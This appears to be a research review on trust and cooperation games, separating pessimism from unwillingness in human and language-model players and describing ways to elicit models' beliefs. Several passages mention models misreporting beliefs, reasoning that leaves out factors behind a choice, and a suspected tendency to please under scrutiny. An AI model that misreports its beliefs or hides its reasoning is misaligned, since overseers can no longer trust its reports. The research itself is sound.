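If pessimism causes defection, people should defect less when they learn that others are more trustworthy than they expected. PsyBlog reports that in the video experiment, people who received full feedback became more trusting as they watched more videos, and handed over their money 70.1 percent of the time. This supports the view that pessimism causes defection in trust games.

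The rise in trust is weaker evidence about a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player defects regardless of what they learn about others. In the trust game, learning that others are more trustworthy than expected should lead both selfish and generous people to trust more, so the rise does not show how many people are conditional cooperators.

In the London experiment, the average belief was already accurate, and first movers who learned the true number cooperated about as often as those who guessed it (57 against 55 percent). Learning the true number was associated with more cooperation among people who exploited cooperation as second movers, who tended to be pessimistic, and with less cooperation among those who repaid it. The groups were small, so either difference could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if the true number corrected both pessimists and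 optimists.

Beliefs may also matter less for trust than this suggests. Medical Xpress (2014) describes six experiments with 645 students in the United States and Germany. In the four that used a trust game, 62 percent trusted a stranger, which Dunning attributes to a sense of duty. The University of Cologne (2026) describes trust as a leap of faith that goes well beyond what people expect of others, partly because openly doubting a stranger is uncomfortable. People who trust out of politeness do so despite their pessimism, so correcting their beliefs cannot make them trust more.

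Fear of betrayal can have the opposite effect. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) cite an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people required a 54 percent chance of a trustworthy partner before trusting, but only a 37 percent chance of winning before entering a lottery. A later study replicated this only in part. Some players may therefore keep refusing to trust even after learning that the chance of a trustworthy partner is one they would accept in a lottery.

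To test whether pessimism causes defection, a researcher can ask all players for their beliefs and then tell a random half the real cooperation rate before they choose. Informed pessimists should cooperate more than uninformed ones, and informed optimists should cooperate less. The uninformed half is necessary because players who gave an extreme first answer may change their minds anyway. If the informed pessimists' beliefs rise above their thresholds and they still defect, pessimism was not the reason they defected.

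### What people expect from language models

People may expect different behavior from a language model than from a human co-player. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game against two other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Each of the three players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, which is shared if players tie. Everyone wants to be below the average, so in equilibrium everyone chooses 0.

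| | Against students | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number chosen | 29 | 23 |
| Students who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. The versions used (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which newer models have long since surpassed) both chose 50.

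The students who expected 0 were therefore wrong by 50, but the error did not stop them from winning. If both models choose 50 and the student chooses x, the target is 2/3 × (100 + x)/3, and any x below 50 is closer to it than 50 is. For a student who chose 0, the target was about 22.

This is only weak evidence about expected cooperation. The students explained their choices in their own words and without payment, and never gave a numerical prediction for the models. The prize was fixed, so the group could not earn more by cooperating. The drop in the average number may partly reflect practice, since students always played against people first. In the three sessions where students played several rounds before the relevant game against people, the difference was only 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

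For a cooperation game, researchers would have to ask people how likely a particular model is to cooperate and compare their answers with how often it cooperates under the same instructions.

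## Getting usable predictions from language models

As with human players, researchers can ask a language model how likely its co-player is to cooperate, then compare the answer with a cooperation threshold or with what the co-players did. But they can't rely on payment to encourage honest answers. Unlike a person, a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can ask for the prediction in one conversation and the choice in another.

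### Points in a prompt are not a payment

Under a proper scoring rule, someone who wants the reward does best by reporting their true beliefs. A prompt can promise a model 100 points for an accurate prediction, but nobody knows whether the points work as an incentive. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider it difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, and they make no assumption about its preferences.

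A prompt can still use a scoring rule to define a good answer for a model. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same probabilities with and without telling them that their answers would be graded by mean squared error, as in the quadratic rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, it changed them considerably more. The larger change looks like sensitivity to wording, and it doesn't show that the answers became more honest.

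Awarding points for predictions could even do harm, because a model that adds up all the points in the prompt may hedge. It is simpler to ask for the prediction and award points only for the game.

### Where to ask

| Source of the prediction | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, before the choice | Prediction and choice share the same reasoning | The question can change the choice |
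| Same conversation, after the choice | The question can't affect the choice | The model's answer may justify the choice |
| Separate conversation | Neither task affects the other | The two conversations may reach different beliefs |
| A copy of the model's unfinished reasoning | Shares the reasoning so far without touching the choice | Needs access to the reasoning, and the interruption may affect the answer |
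| The written reasoning itself | No extra question | The reasoning may leave the prediction out |

Akata and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to predict first changed its play, so asking for the prediction in a separate conversation is the safest default. However, the same model can form different beliefs in two conversations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about the same unknown fact, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

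Suppose a model cooperates when it thinks its co-player's probability of cooperating is above 0.8. Its reasoning leads it to a probability of 0.9 in half of the games and 0.5 in the rest, so it cooperates half of the time. Its predictions from separate conversations average 0.7, which wrongly suggests that the model should always defect. The researcher should instead compare the share of predictions above 0.8 with the cooperation rate, which are both 50 percent here.

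A researcher can link a prediction to a specific choice by copying the model's unfinished reasoning, asking for the prediction in one copy and letting the other continue to a choice. Smolin and Wilder found that answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

### A protocol for the example game

1. Describe the game with neutral names for the two actions, and say who or what the co-player is.
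2. Prepare versions that swap which name means cooperation and which action comes first.
3. Ask for the choice in one set of new conversations. In another set, ask for the probability that the co-player will cooperate, as a number from 0 to 100.
4. Repeat every version many times, at the randomness setting the model normally runs with.
5. Add a set in which the model predicts and then chooses, to measure how much the question changes its play.
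6. Report refusals and unreadable answers instead of quietly dropping them.

The swaps matter because models can favour a label. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that the model often gave the best action a probability above 90 percent when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". The preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. If a model would cooperate half of the time without this bias, and the letter A adds 20 percentage points, it will cooperate in 70 percent of games when A means cooperation and 30 percent when B does. Averaging the two versions recovers the unbiased rate of 50 percent, as long as the bias is equally strong in both.

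Repeating a conversation many times takes little effort and makes the results more precise. An observed cooperation rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of over 40 percentage points with five conversations, but only about 10 with 100. Even a thousand answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt, so it is better to spread the repetitions over several wordings and payoffs. Setting the randomness to zero hides how often the model would otherwise cooperate, because a model that would cooperate 51 percent of the time would then do so every time.

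Asking for a single numerical probability is usually enough for strong models. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each case, including a numerical probability, verbal ratings, decisions and bets. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer summary for weak models, so researchers studying weak models should ask in several formats.

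Another method is to have the model answer in one word and read off the probability it gives to each possible word. These probabilities can differ from the model's belief about the co-player. For example, a model that puts the chance of cooperation at 60 percent might answer "cooperate" almost every time when asked what the co-player will do.

Whole percentages are precise enough for comparison with a threshold. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's forecasts contradict each other in ways that would let someone place bets with a guaranteed profit. It elicits forecasts to four decimal places because rounding itself could create such contradictions. The average profit from GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts was about 0.2 percent of the amount staked. Contradictions that small would rarely change which side of an 80 percent threshold a prediction falls on.

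Unreadable answers can be a bigger problem. In cases from Werewolf, a game about finding a hidden enemy among the players, Llama 3.1 70B answered all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions in a usable form 63 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in every case. If a model fails to give usable answers mainly when it is unsure about the co-player, the remaining answers will make it look more confident than it is.

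### Testing a stated belief without payment

Yamin and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model's stated probabilities can explain its choices. To run them, a researcher needs the model's predictions, its choices from separate conversations and the true outcomes, but not knowledge of its preferences.

If a model's stated probability reflects everything its choice is based on, then the choice should not help predict the outcome among cases with the same stated probability. If it does help, the choice reflects something that the stated probability leaves out.

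**Choices should shift consistently with the belief.** As the stated probability of an outcome rises, the model should more often choose the actions that are relatively better under that outcome. To test this, the researcher sorts the predictions into five groups from low to high and checks whether any fixed set of preferences could explain how the choices change from group to group.

Both tests are necessary. A model that predicts and chooses at random passes the first one, because its choices carry no information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both exactly when its behaviour matches that of some approximately rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. Passing both doesn't prove that the model holds that belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its belief and still pass. A model with a wrong belief can also pass as easily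 as one with a correct belief.

Their data come from four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout estimated the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 15 percent for Llama and 5 or 6 percent for the others. In the second test, nine combinations showed a clear, consistent shift, six were compatible with no shift, and Llama's choices in the fever task shifted inconsistently.

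In a cooperation game, the outcome to predict is the co-player's move. Suppose a model gives each of 100 co-players with different records a 60 percent chance of cooperating, and 60 of them cooperate. The model itself cooperates with 50 of the 100. If 40 of those 50 cooperated and only 20 of the other 50 did, the model's choices partly separated cooperators from defectors, although its predictions did not.

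There are some complications that diagnoses don't have:

- The model may like some co-players more than others. If it is kinder to people with a friendly description, and they also cooperate more, its choices will predict their moves even if its stated beliefs are complete and honest. The descriptions should therefore differ in evidence about the co-player and in as little else as possible.
- If the co-player is a copy of the model, the same wording may push both towards cooperation. Their choices will then be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. Recorded moves by other players avoid this.
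- Like best-response rates, both tests need a game in which even a selfish player's best choice depends on the belief, such as the first move in a trust game.

The choices can also shift in either direction, so a model can pass whether it acts like the inequity-averse player or like the altruist with a weight of 0.5.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

With an open model, a researcher can also look for beliefs in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that gives each of these numbers a weight. The researcher trains the probe on games where the right answer is known, then tests it on new games.

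Sobotka and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, mid-sized open models from 2024 and 2025. The models played two-action games with random payoffs, The Chameleon (a game of hidden identities) and a version of poker. For four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy and secret card, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

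The probes may have been more accurate than the models' own reports because they were trained on thousands of correct answers and the models were not. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained an equally simple formula directly on the information in the prompt. It did much worse than the probes at finding the game's equilibrium, so the models had computed something useful for that task. But it did almost as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. Beliefs about the opponent matter most in a cooperation game, and for these the probes' advantage is weak evidence that the models had information they didn't report.

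In the two-action games, best responding to the belief the probe inferred would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. This figure counts even tiny gains. The comparison uses the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so a model that picked the better action nine times out of ten would still gain by always picking it. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's own play achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random choice. Best responding to the models' verbal predictions would also have earned more than their own play.

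The researchers also pushed the activations towards a belief that the opponent was using a different strategy. In the two-action games, this moved play in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The inferred belief therefore seems to influence the choice, but not strongly.

The prompts allowed only a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Newer models seem to do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. In a cooperation game, a lower payoff doesn't prove that a model made a mistake, because it may have given up points on purpose to help the other player.

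### Belief and action, sentence by sentence

A model that reasons in writing may change its prediction several times before it chooses. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a study led by co-author Chaipat Tirapongprasert, followed these changes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The study used one small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies and saw only the previous ten rounds.

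After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers interrupted a copy of the model and asked which strategy the opponent was using and whether the model would cooperate or defect. Against an opponent that always defected, the model's belief about the strategy typically reached its final value 29 percent of the way through the reasoning. Against tit for tat, which copies the model's last move, it took until 88 percent. The action typically settled only at 98 percent. Against all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse.

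This suggests that the model's beliefs shaped its choices, but the order may partly come from the prompt, which told the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and what action would serve it best, in that order. Testing a prompt that mentions the action first would be a useful check.

Reasoning did not always help. Against tit for tat, the probability of cooperation, the best action, fell from 71 percent before reasoning to 35 percent after. In almost 95 percent of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong strategy, it had held the right one earlier, and it seldom reconsidered after making the mistake. Part of this may be reasonable doubt, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player looks exactly like one who always defects. A researcher who asks only at the end would record the model's pessimism but miss that it developed during the reasoning.

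The written reasoning may also be incomplete. Das and Dube used a method that estimates which words a model's activations are leading towards. In 74 percent of rounds, words related to exploitation appeared among these candidates but never in the text. The method lists 20 candidates at every position in a long text, so some matches may mean little. Still, if the written reasoning doesn't mention a fear of exploitation, that is poor evidence that the fear didn't affect the model's choice.

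### Do models act on their predictions?

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would bet in line with their forecasts of real events when offered market odds. A model that puts an event at 70 percent when the market says 60 should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its forecasts more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT-4o models often fell below half. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. But the prompt told them that the market was fair, which gave them a reason to distrust their forecasts.

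Smolin and Wilder found that newer models were much more consistent. They used a model's answers to some of their questions to infer a single number for its belief about each case, then predicted its remaining answers from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of answers in the right order. They also told models to act only above a certain probability, which they expressed directly, as a bet, or as penalties for errors. The strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, applied nearly the same threshold however it was expressed. Weaker models often applied a higher one when it was expressed as a bet.

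Whether a model acts on its prediction can also depend on how it learns about the other player. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) used games in which each further step of reasoning about the opponent leads to a different choice. In one, players ask for 50 to 70 points and earn a large bonus if they ask for exactly two fewer than the opponent. A naive player asks for 70, a player who expects this asks for 68, and so on.

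When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models' choices were almost always consistent with their predictions. This is partly expected, since Zhang and Sarkar took the predictions from the reasoning that led to the choices. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, their choices were sometimes inconsistent with their predictions. Against the most sophisticated opponents in this game, they identified the opponent almost exactly but still defaulted to 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

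A contribution schedule for a model should consist of real choices at each level of cooperation, not answers about what it would do, because those answers may not match its behaviour. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had models play the first mover in a trust game as characters with different ages, personalities and political views. The models also predicted how these traits would affect the amount sent and how much a character would send in later rounds. The predictions about traits often failed to match the simulated play, and those about later rounds were mostly less accurate for rounds further ahead.

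| Study | Models | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Mannekote and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 27B (all from 2024) | Their own play in a role |
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three small open models (2024 and 2025) | Real-world events |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout (2025) | Diagnoses |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B (2024 and 2025) | Opponents' strategies and hidden information |
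| Das and Dube | One 14-billion-parameter model (2025) | The opponent's strategy in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Zhang and Sarkar | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Opponents' moves |
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra (2024 to 2026) | Kidney disease, hidden roles, results of experiments |

The most reassuring results come from the newest models, but mostly on tasks where a player's interests don't conflict with the co-player's. The only study of beliefs about a co-player in a prisoner's dilemma used a small model. An evaluator who wants to explain a current model's defections should therefore first check that the model's choices follow its predictions in that game.

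## Splitting language-model defection into pessimism and unwillingness

GPT-5.2 always defected in the last of the 20 rounds. De Melo and colleagues also asked it what it expected its generous partners to do in that round. In several conditions, its answers show that pessimism does not explain the defections.

### Expectations and choices in the last round

The payoffs were the same as in the example game. Before each new round, the researchers asked how likely the partner was to choose "green", the neutral name for cooperation, on a scale from −50 ("likely blue") to 50 ("likely green"). They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

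The partners followed scripts. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. At the start, the model read either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. After each round, it also saw a picture of the partner's face, whose expressions suggested cooperative, neutral or competitive intentions. The table gives the average expectation for the last round against generous partners, and how many of ten runs ended in cooperation.

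| Reputation, expressions | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, cooperative | 0.88, 0 of 10 | 0.98, 10 of 10 | 1.00, 10 of 10 |
| Good, neutral | 0.75, 0 of 10 | 0.96, 10 of 10 | 1.00, 8 of 10 |
| Good, competitive | 0.48, 0 of 10 | 0.86, 10 of 10 | 0.89, 8 of 10 |
| Unknown, cooperative | 0.74, 0 of 10 | 0.96, 10 of 10 | 0.95, 8 of 10 |
| Unknown, neutral | 0.80, 0 of 10 | 0.93, 10 of 10 | 0.97, 10 of 10 |
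| Unknown, competitive | 0.41, 0 of 10 | 0.77, 10 of 10 | 0.60, 2 of 10 |
| Bad, cooperative | 0.20, 0 of 10 | 0.89, 10 of 10 | 0.81, 5 of 10 |
| Bad, neutral | 0.39, 0 of 10 | 0.86, 10 of 10 | 0.65, 4 of 10 |
| Bad, competitive | 0.16, 0 of 10 | 0.77, 10 of 10 | 0.25, 0 of 10 |

The cells where GPT-5.2 had high expectations of cooperation are the useful ones for separating pessimism from unwillingness. With an expectation of 0.88, the inequity-averse player with a threshold of 0.8 would cooperate, but GPT-5.2 never did. We can learn very little from the three cells with a bad reputation, because GPT-5.2's expectations there were so low.

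GPT-5.2's earlier moves support the same reading. When the partner's reputation was good, "always cooperate" was the simple strategy that best described its play over the whole game. It stopped cooperating when no later rounds remained. Confusion about the payoffs probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.2 cooperated every time in a control game where cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. But GPT-5.2 could still have a very high threshold, because the player with an envy parameter of 4, whose threshold is about 0.95, would also have defected in all nine cells.

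Claude 4.6's average expectation of cooperation never fell below 0.77, so these cells can't show what it does when it expects defection. They suggest that any threshold it has for cooperating is below about 0.77. The models generally defected in the last round against a second kind of scripted partner, which exploited cooperation, so Claude's cooperation was probably conditional.

Gemini 3 is the only one of the three models whose choices varied with its expectations. De Melo and colleagues write that it always cooperated with partners of good reputation, but their table shows that it did so in 26 of 30 runs. Across the nine cells, the correlation between expectation and cooperation is about 0.95. At expectations of 0.60, 0.81 and 1.00, the inequity-averse player from the worked example, with some randomness added through the logit rule (τ = 0.5), would cooperate 12, 52 and 88 percent of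 the time. Gemini 3 cooperated 20, 50 and 90 percent of the time. Many other preferences would fit nine small cells about as well, and a bad reputation may have lowered Gemini's willingness to be kind as well as its expectations.

There are other reasons for caution:

- The scale ran between two labels, so 0.48 means "almost neutral" and may not be a probability of 48 percent.
- Zero cooperation in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent. For the 30 runs with a good reputation, the limit is about 10 percent.
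- The models answered the expectation question in the same conversation as the game, round after round, and no control group played without it.
- The partners could not adapt, so the results describe play against two fixed scripts.

An advantage of the scripts is that they make the right expectation easy to work out. After mutual cooperation, a generous partner was certain to cooperate again, so GPT-5.2's expectation of 0.48 was probably too low. Correcting it would hardly have helped, because the model also defected when its expectation was 0.88.

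### Adding up two gaps

In a public goods game, researchers can try to put a number on each explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, split each contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + belief error + deviation from own expectation.

The belief error is again the player's stated expectation minus the others' average contribution, and the deviation is the player's own contribution minus that expectation. Suppose the others contribute 0.60 of their wealth on average, a player expects 0.45, and the player contributes 0.30. The belief error and the deviation are then both −0.15. Hu and colleagues interpret the belief error as pessimism and the deviation as a preference for free riding.

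They applied this to groups of ten that played for ten rounds. The pot tripled, so a player got back 0.3 tokens for each token they contributed, and players carried their wealth from round to round. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 controlled the players, except that some groups included one or two "anchors", programs that always contributed everything. In every round, the models wrote out their reasoning, predicted the others' average contribution and then chose their own.

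Without anchors, contributions fell over the rounds. With two anchors they rose. Yet the anchors also made both gaps more negative, by 0.050 for the belief error and 0.041 for the deviation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models stayed sceptical of the group's generosity and exploited the safety that the anchors provided. (The regression includes interactions and uses DeepSeek-V3 as its reference model, so these figures seem to describe DeepSeek in the baseline conditions more than all three models.)

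The formula always adds up because the expectation is added once and subtracted once, but this doesn't make the last term, the deviation, a preference. If a player always contributes 0.5, the deviation falls as their expectation rises: it is +0.1 when they expect 0.4, zero when they expect 0.5 and −0.2 when they expect 0.7.

Such a player can produce something close to the published result. In a group where all the models always contribute 0.5 and initially expect 0.5, replacing two of them with anchors raises the average contribution that each remaining model faces to (2 × 1 + 7 × 0.5)/9, or 0.61. If the models raise their expectations only halfway, to about 0.56, the belief error is −0.05 and the deviation is −0.06. The real models did not behave like this, since their contributions grew. But slow updating looks like pessimism when a group's contributions are rising and like optimism when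 they are falling.

Partial matching has a similar effect. If a player raises their contribution by 4 points for every 10-point rise in expectation, the deviation falls by 6 points each time. The average human schedule in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment implies roughly this rate of matching.

The belief error measures how wrong the player was, but a researcher usually wants to know how much the player would have contributed with a correct belief. Three players with the same numbers (0.60, 0.45 and 0.30) would each have contributed a different amount if their beliefs had been correct.

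| The player's rule | Contribution if they expected 0.60 | Lost to pessimism | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.15 less than expected | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gives two-thirds of what they expect | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Always gives 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Only the first player fits the additive formula. To find out which rule a model follows, a researcher needs its contribution schedule.

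An inaccurate belief report also moves part of the gap from one term to the other. If the player in the example really expected 0.35 but stated 0.45, the true belief error was −0.25 and the true deviation was only −0.05.

GPT-4.1 was an exception. When everyone's contributions were public and there were two anchors, its deviation shifted upwards, by 0.038 in the relevant interaction term, and became positive, according to Hu and colleagues. They suspect a tendency to please under scrutiny. An equally simple possibility is that the model followed the anchors' visible example instead of the group average it had predicted.

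Finally, Hu and colleagues moved every model to a one-shot game with "9 new strangers". Past experience with anchors made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 invested very little, except after public games with two anchors, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 4.1 of 10 tokens and Gemini's investments stayed high. They infer that the models had not adopted a cooperative norm. But their analysis of this test uses only the investments, so a low investment could again reflect either unwillingness to cooperate or an expectation that strangers would invest little.

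### Where the split came from

Hu and colleagues adapted their split from *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* (Schuch, Nhim and Richter, 2025), which reports an experiment in Cambodia. Groups had to reach a threshold, and the researchers described the task either as creating a public good or as avoiding a public bad. When the task was described as avoiding a public bad, players expected more of each other but contributed less and succeeded less often.

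Schuch and colleagues compare contributions with the best response to a player's beliefs, which in a threshold game changes with those beliefs. Suppose a group needs 60 units and a player expects the others to give 50. If reaching the threshold is worth contributing for, the best response is 10. The player gives 15, but the others give only 40, so the group falls 5 units short. The player overestimated the others' contributions by 10 units but gave only 5 more than the best response. Schuch and colleagues found this pattern in the negative version, where contributions exceeded the best response by too little to make up for players' optimism.

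Hu and colleagues used a linear game, in which a selfish player's best response is zero whatever the player believes. They measured deviations from the player's own expectation rather than from zero, which in effect treats perfect matching as neutral. Few people match perfectly, and there is no particular reason to think that language models do.

### GPT-4o beside human players

Sequential games avoid much of this difficulty, since the second mover has nothing to guess. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o the games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with 112 people. GPT-4o stated its choices and its beliefs about the other player in one short reply, without room to reason. These are the averages over six sequential prisoner's dilemmas:

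| | People: own choice | People: belief about others | GPT-4o: own choice | GPT-4o: belief about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| Repays cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% |

People expected others to behave roughly as they did, but GPT-4o predicted that others would cooperate much less than it did. Projection therefore cannot explain its answers.

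GPT-4o's second moves fit the pattern of a conditional cooperator, but its first moves are harder to explain because they hardly responded to the payoffs. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 45 points each, mutual defection 15, a lone defector 90 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o's average beliefs for this version were that 63 percent of second movers would cooperate after cooperation and 32 percent after defection. A first mover with those beliefs can expect about 32 points from cooperating and 39 from defecting. Under GPT-4o's stated beliefs, defecting pays more in three of the six versions and cooperating pays more in the other three, yet it cooperated at least 94 percent of the time in all six.

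Lu and colleagues also fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's preference model, which includes envy, guilt and a Kantian concern. GPT-4o's guilt parameter was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy parameter was 0.04, compared with 0.16. Lu and colleagues stress that these parameters summarise behaviour within the preference model and may not describe anything real inside GPT-4o.

De Melo and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o, so their data can be used to check the estimates. In the example game, Lu and colleagues' parameters imply a cooperation threshold of about 45 percent. In the last round with de Melo and colleagues' generous partners, GPT-4o cooperated in 37 of 39 runs at an average expectation of 0.63, in 11 of 39 at 0.53 and in 9 of 39 at 0.44. This puts the threshold nearer to 0.55 or 0.60. The two thresholds are fairly close, given that the studies used different prompts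 and scales. In de Melo and colleagues' data, GPT-4o also defected when it expected less of its partner, which the first moves in Lu and colleagues' data would not have suggested.

The same paper contains a clear example of unwillingness. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated and had low expectations of others. If they had played only a simultaneous game, either pessimism or unwillingness could have explained their defection. But they also defected as second movers after the first mover had cooperated, and pessimism about the other player's choice can't explain that.

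### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

A model may also defect because it plans badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with several kinds of decision error, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. It uses Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, with 500 scenarios per game.

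Abels and colleagues removed the need to infer beliefs by telling the language model which rule its scripted partner followed. Their statistical model assumed that the language model used this information. Much as with a contribution schedule, an unwilling player can then no longer be mistaken for a pessimistic one. The researchers warn that with unknown partners, wrong expectations could distort the estimated preferences.

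Even after disclosure, a low contribution can come from little concern for the partner, from ignoring later rounds or from discounting them. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision errors. Varying the game's length and payoffs helps because the explanations then predict different choices.

The study found that in 15 standard choice tasks, such as dividing money with someone who cannot respond, all three models' choices gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The difference persisted in the last round, so difficulty with planning ahead cannot fully explain it. An evaluator who measured willingness with the standard tasks would have expected generous play and might have blamed its absence on pessimism.

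### Contributions that neither explanation fits

Splitting defection into pessimism and unwillingness assumes that a model responds to its situation at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), tested this with a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up with less than 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with some probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

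In groups of identical models, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed close to 20 units at every positive level of risk. Contributing that much maximises a group's average earnings only when the risk is above 50 percent. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero. A contribution then costs the player money and benefits nobody, so neither optimism nor altruism can explain it. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default.

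Some models' choices did not seem to come from misunderstanding the game. In separate conversations, three of the five mostly identified which strategy paid more and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions stayed about the same. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered did change their play at zero risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Some of what looks like willingness to cooperate is therefore a guess about the prompt's intended goal.

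The models reacted to their partners. With scripted partners who always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for four models, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent. But the reactions were often unhelpful. When the partners contributed nothing, so that the group could not reach the target, no model kept all of its money. Qwen3-235B wasted about 12 units per game after the outcome was settled. The models played 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners optimally, and the optimum in all 186 was the equal split.

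In 99.7 percent of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave exactly 2 units in every round when grouped with its own copies, making it a real example of the player who always contributes half. The additive formula would have assigned it a different "preference" for each expectation it stated.

### When the co-player is a copy

When a model plays against a copy of itself, its prediction about the co-player depends on its own decision, which is not normally the case with other co-players. Both copies will probably reach the same decision, so a model that is about to defect has good reason to predict defection.

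In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar, as a percentage, the other agent's decision-making was to theirs. When they weren't told, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they were told, six models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, with most of the change complete by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and never cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

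In their written reasoning, some models treated the similarity as the chance, s, that the co-player would make the same choice. If the co-player defects whenever it does not follow the model's choice, cooperating in the example game earns 5s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 3s, and defecting earns 3. Cooperating is therefore better if s is above one third.

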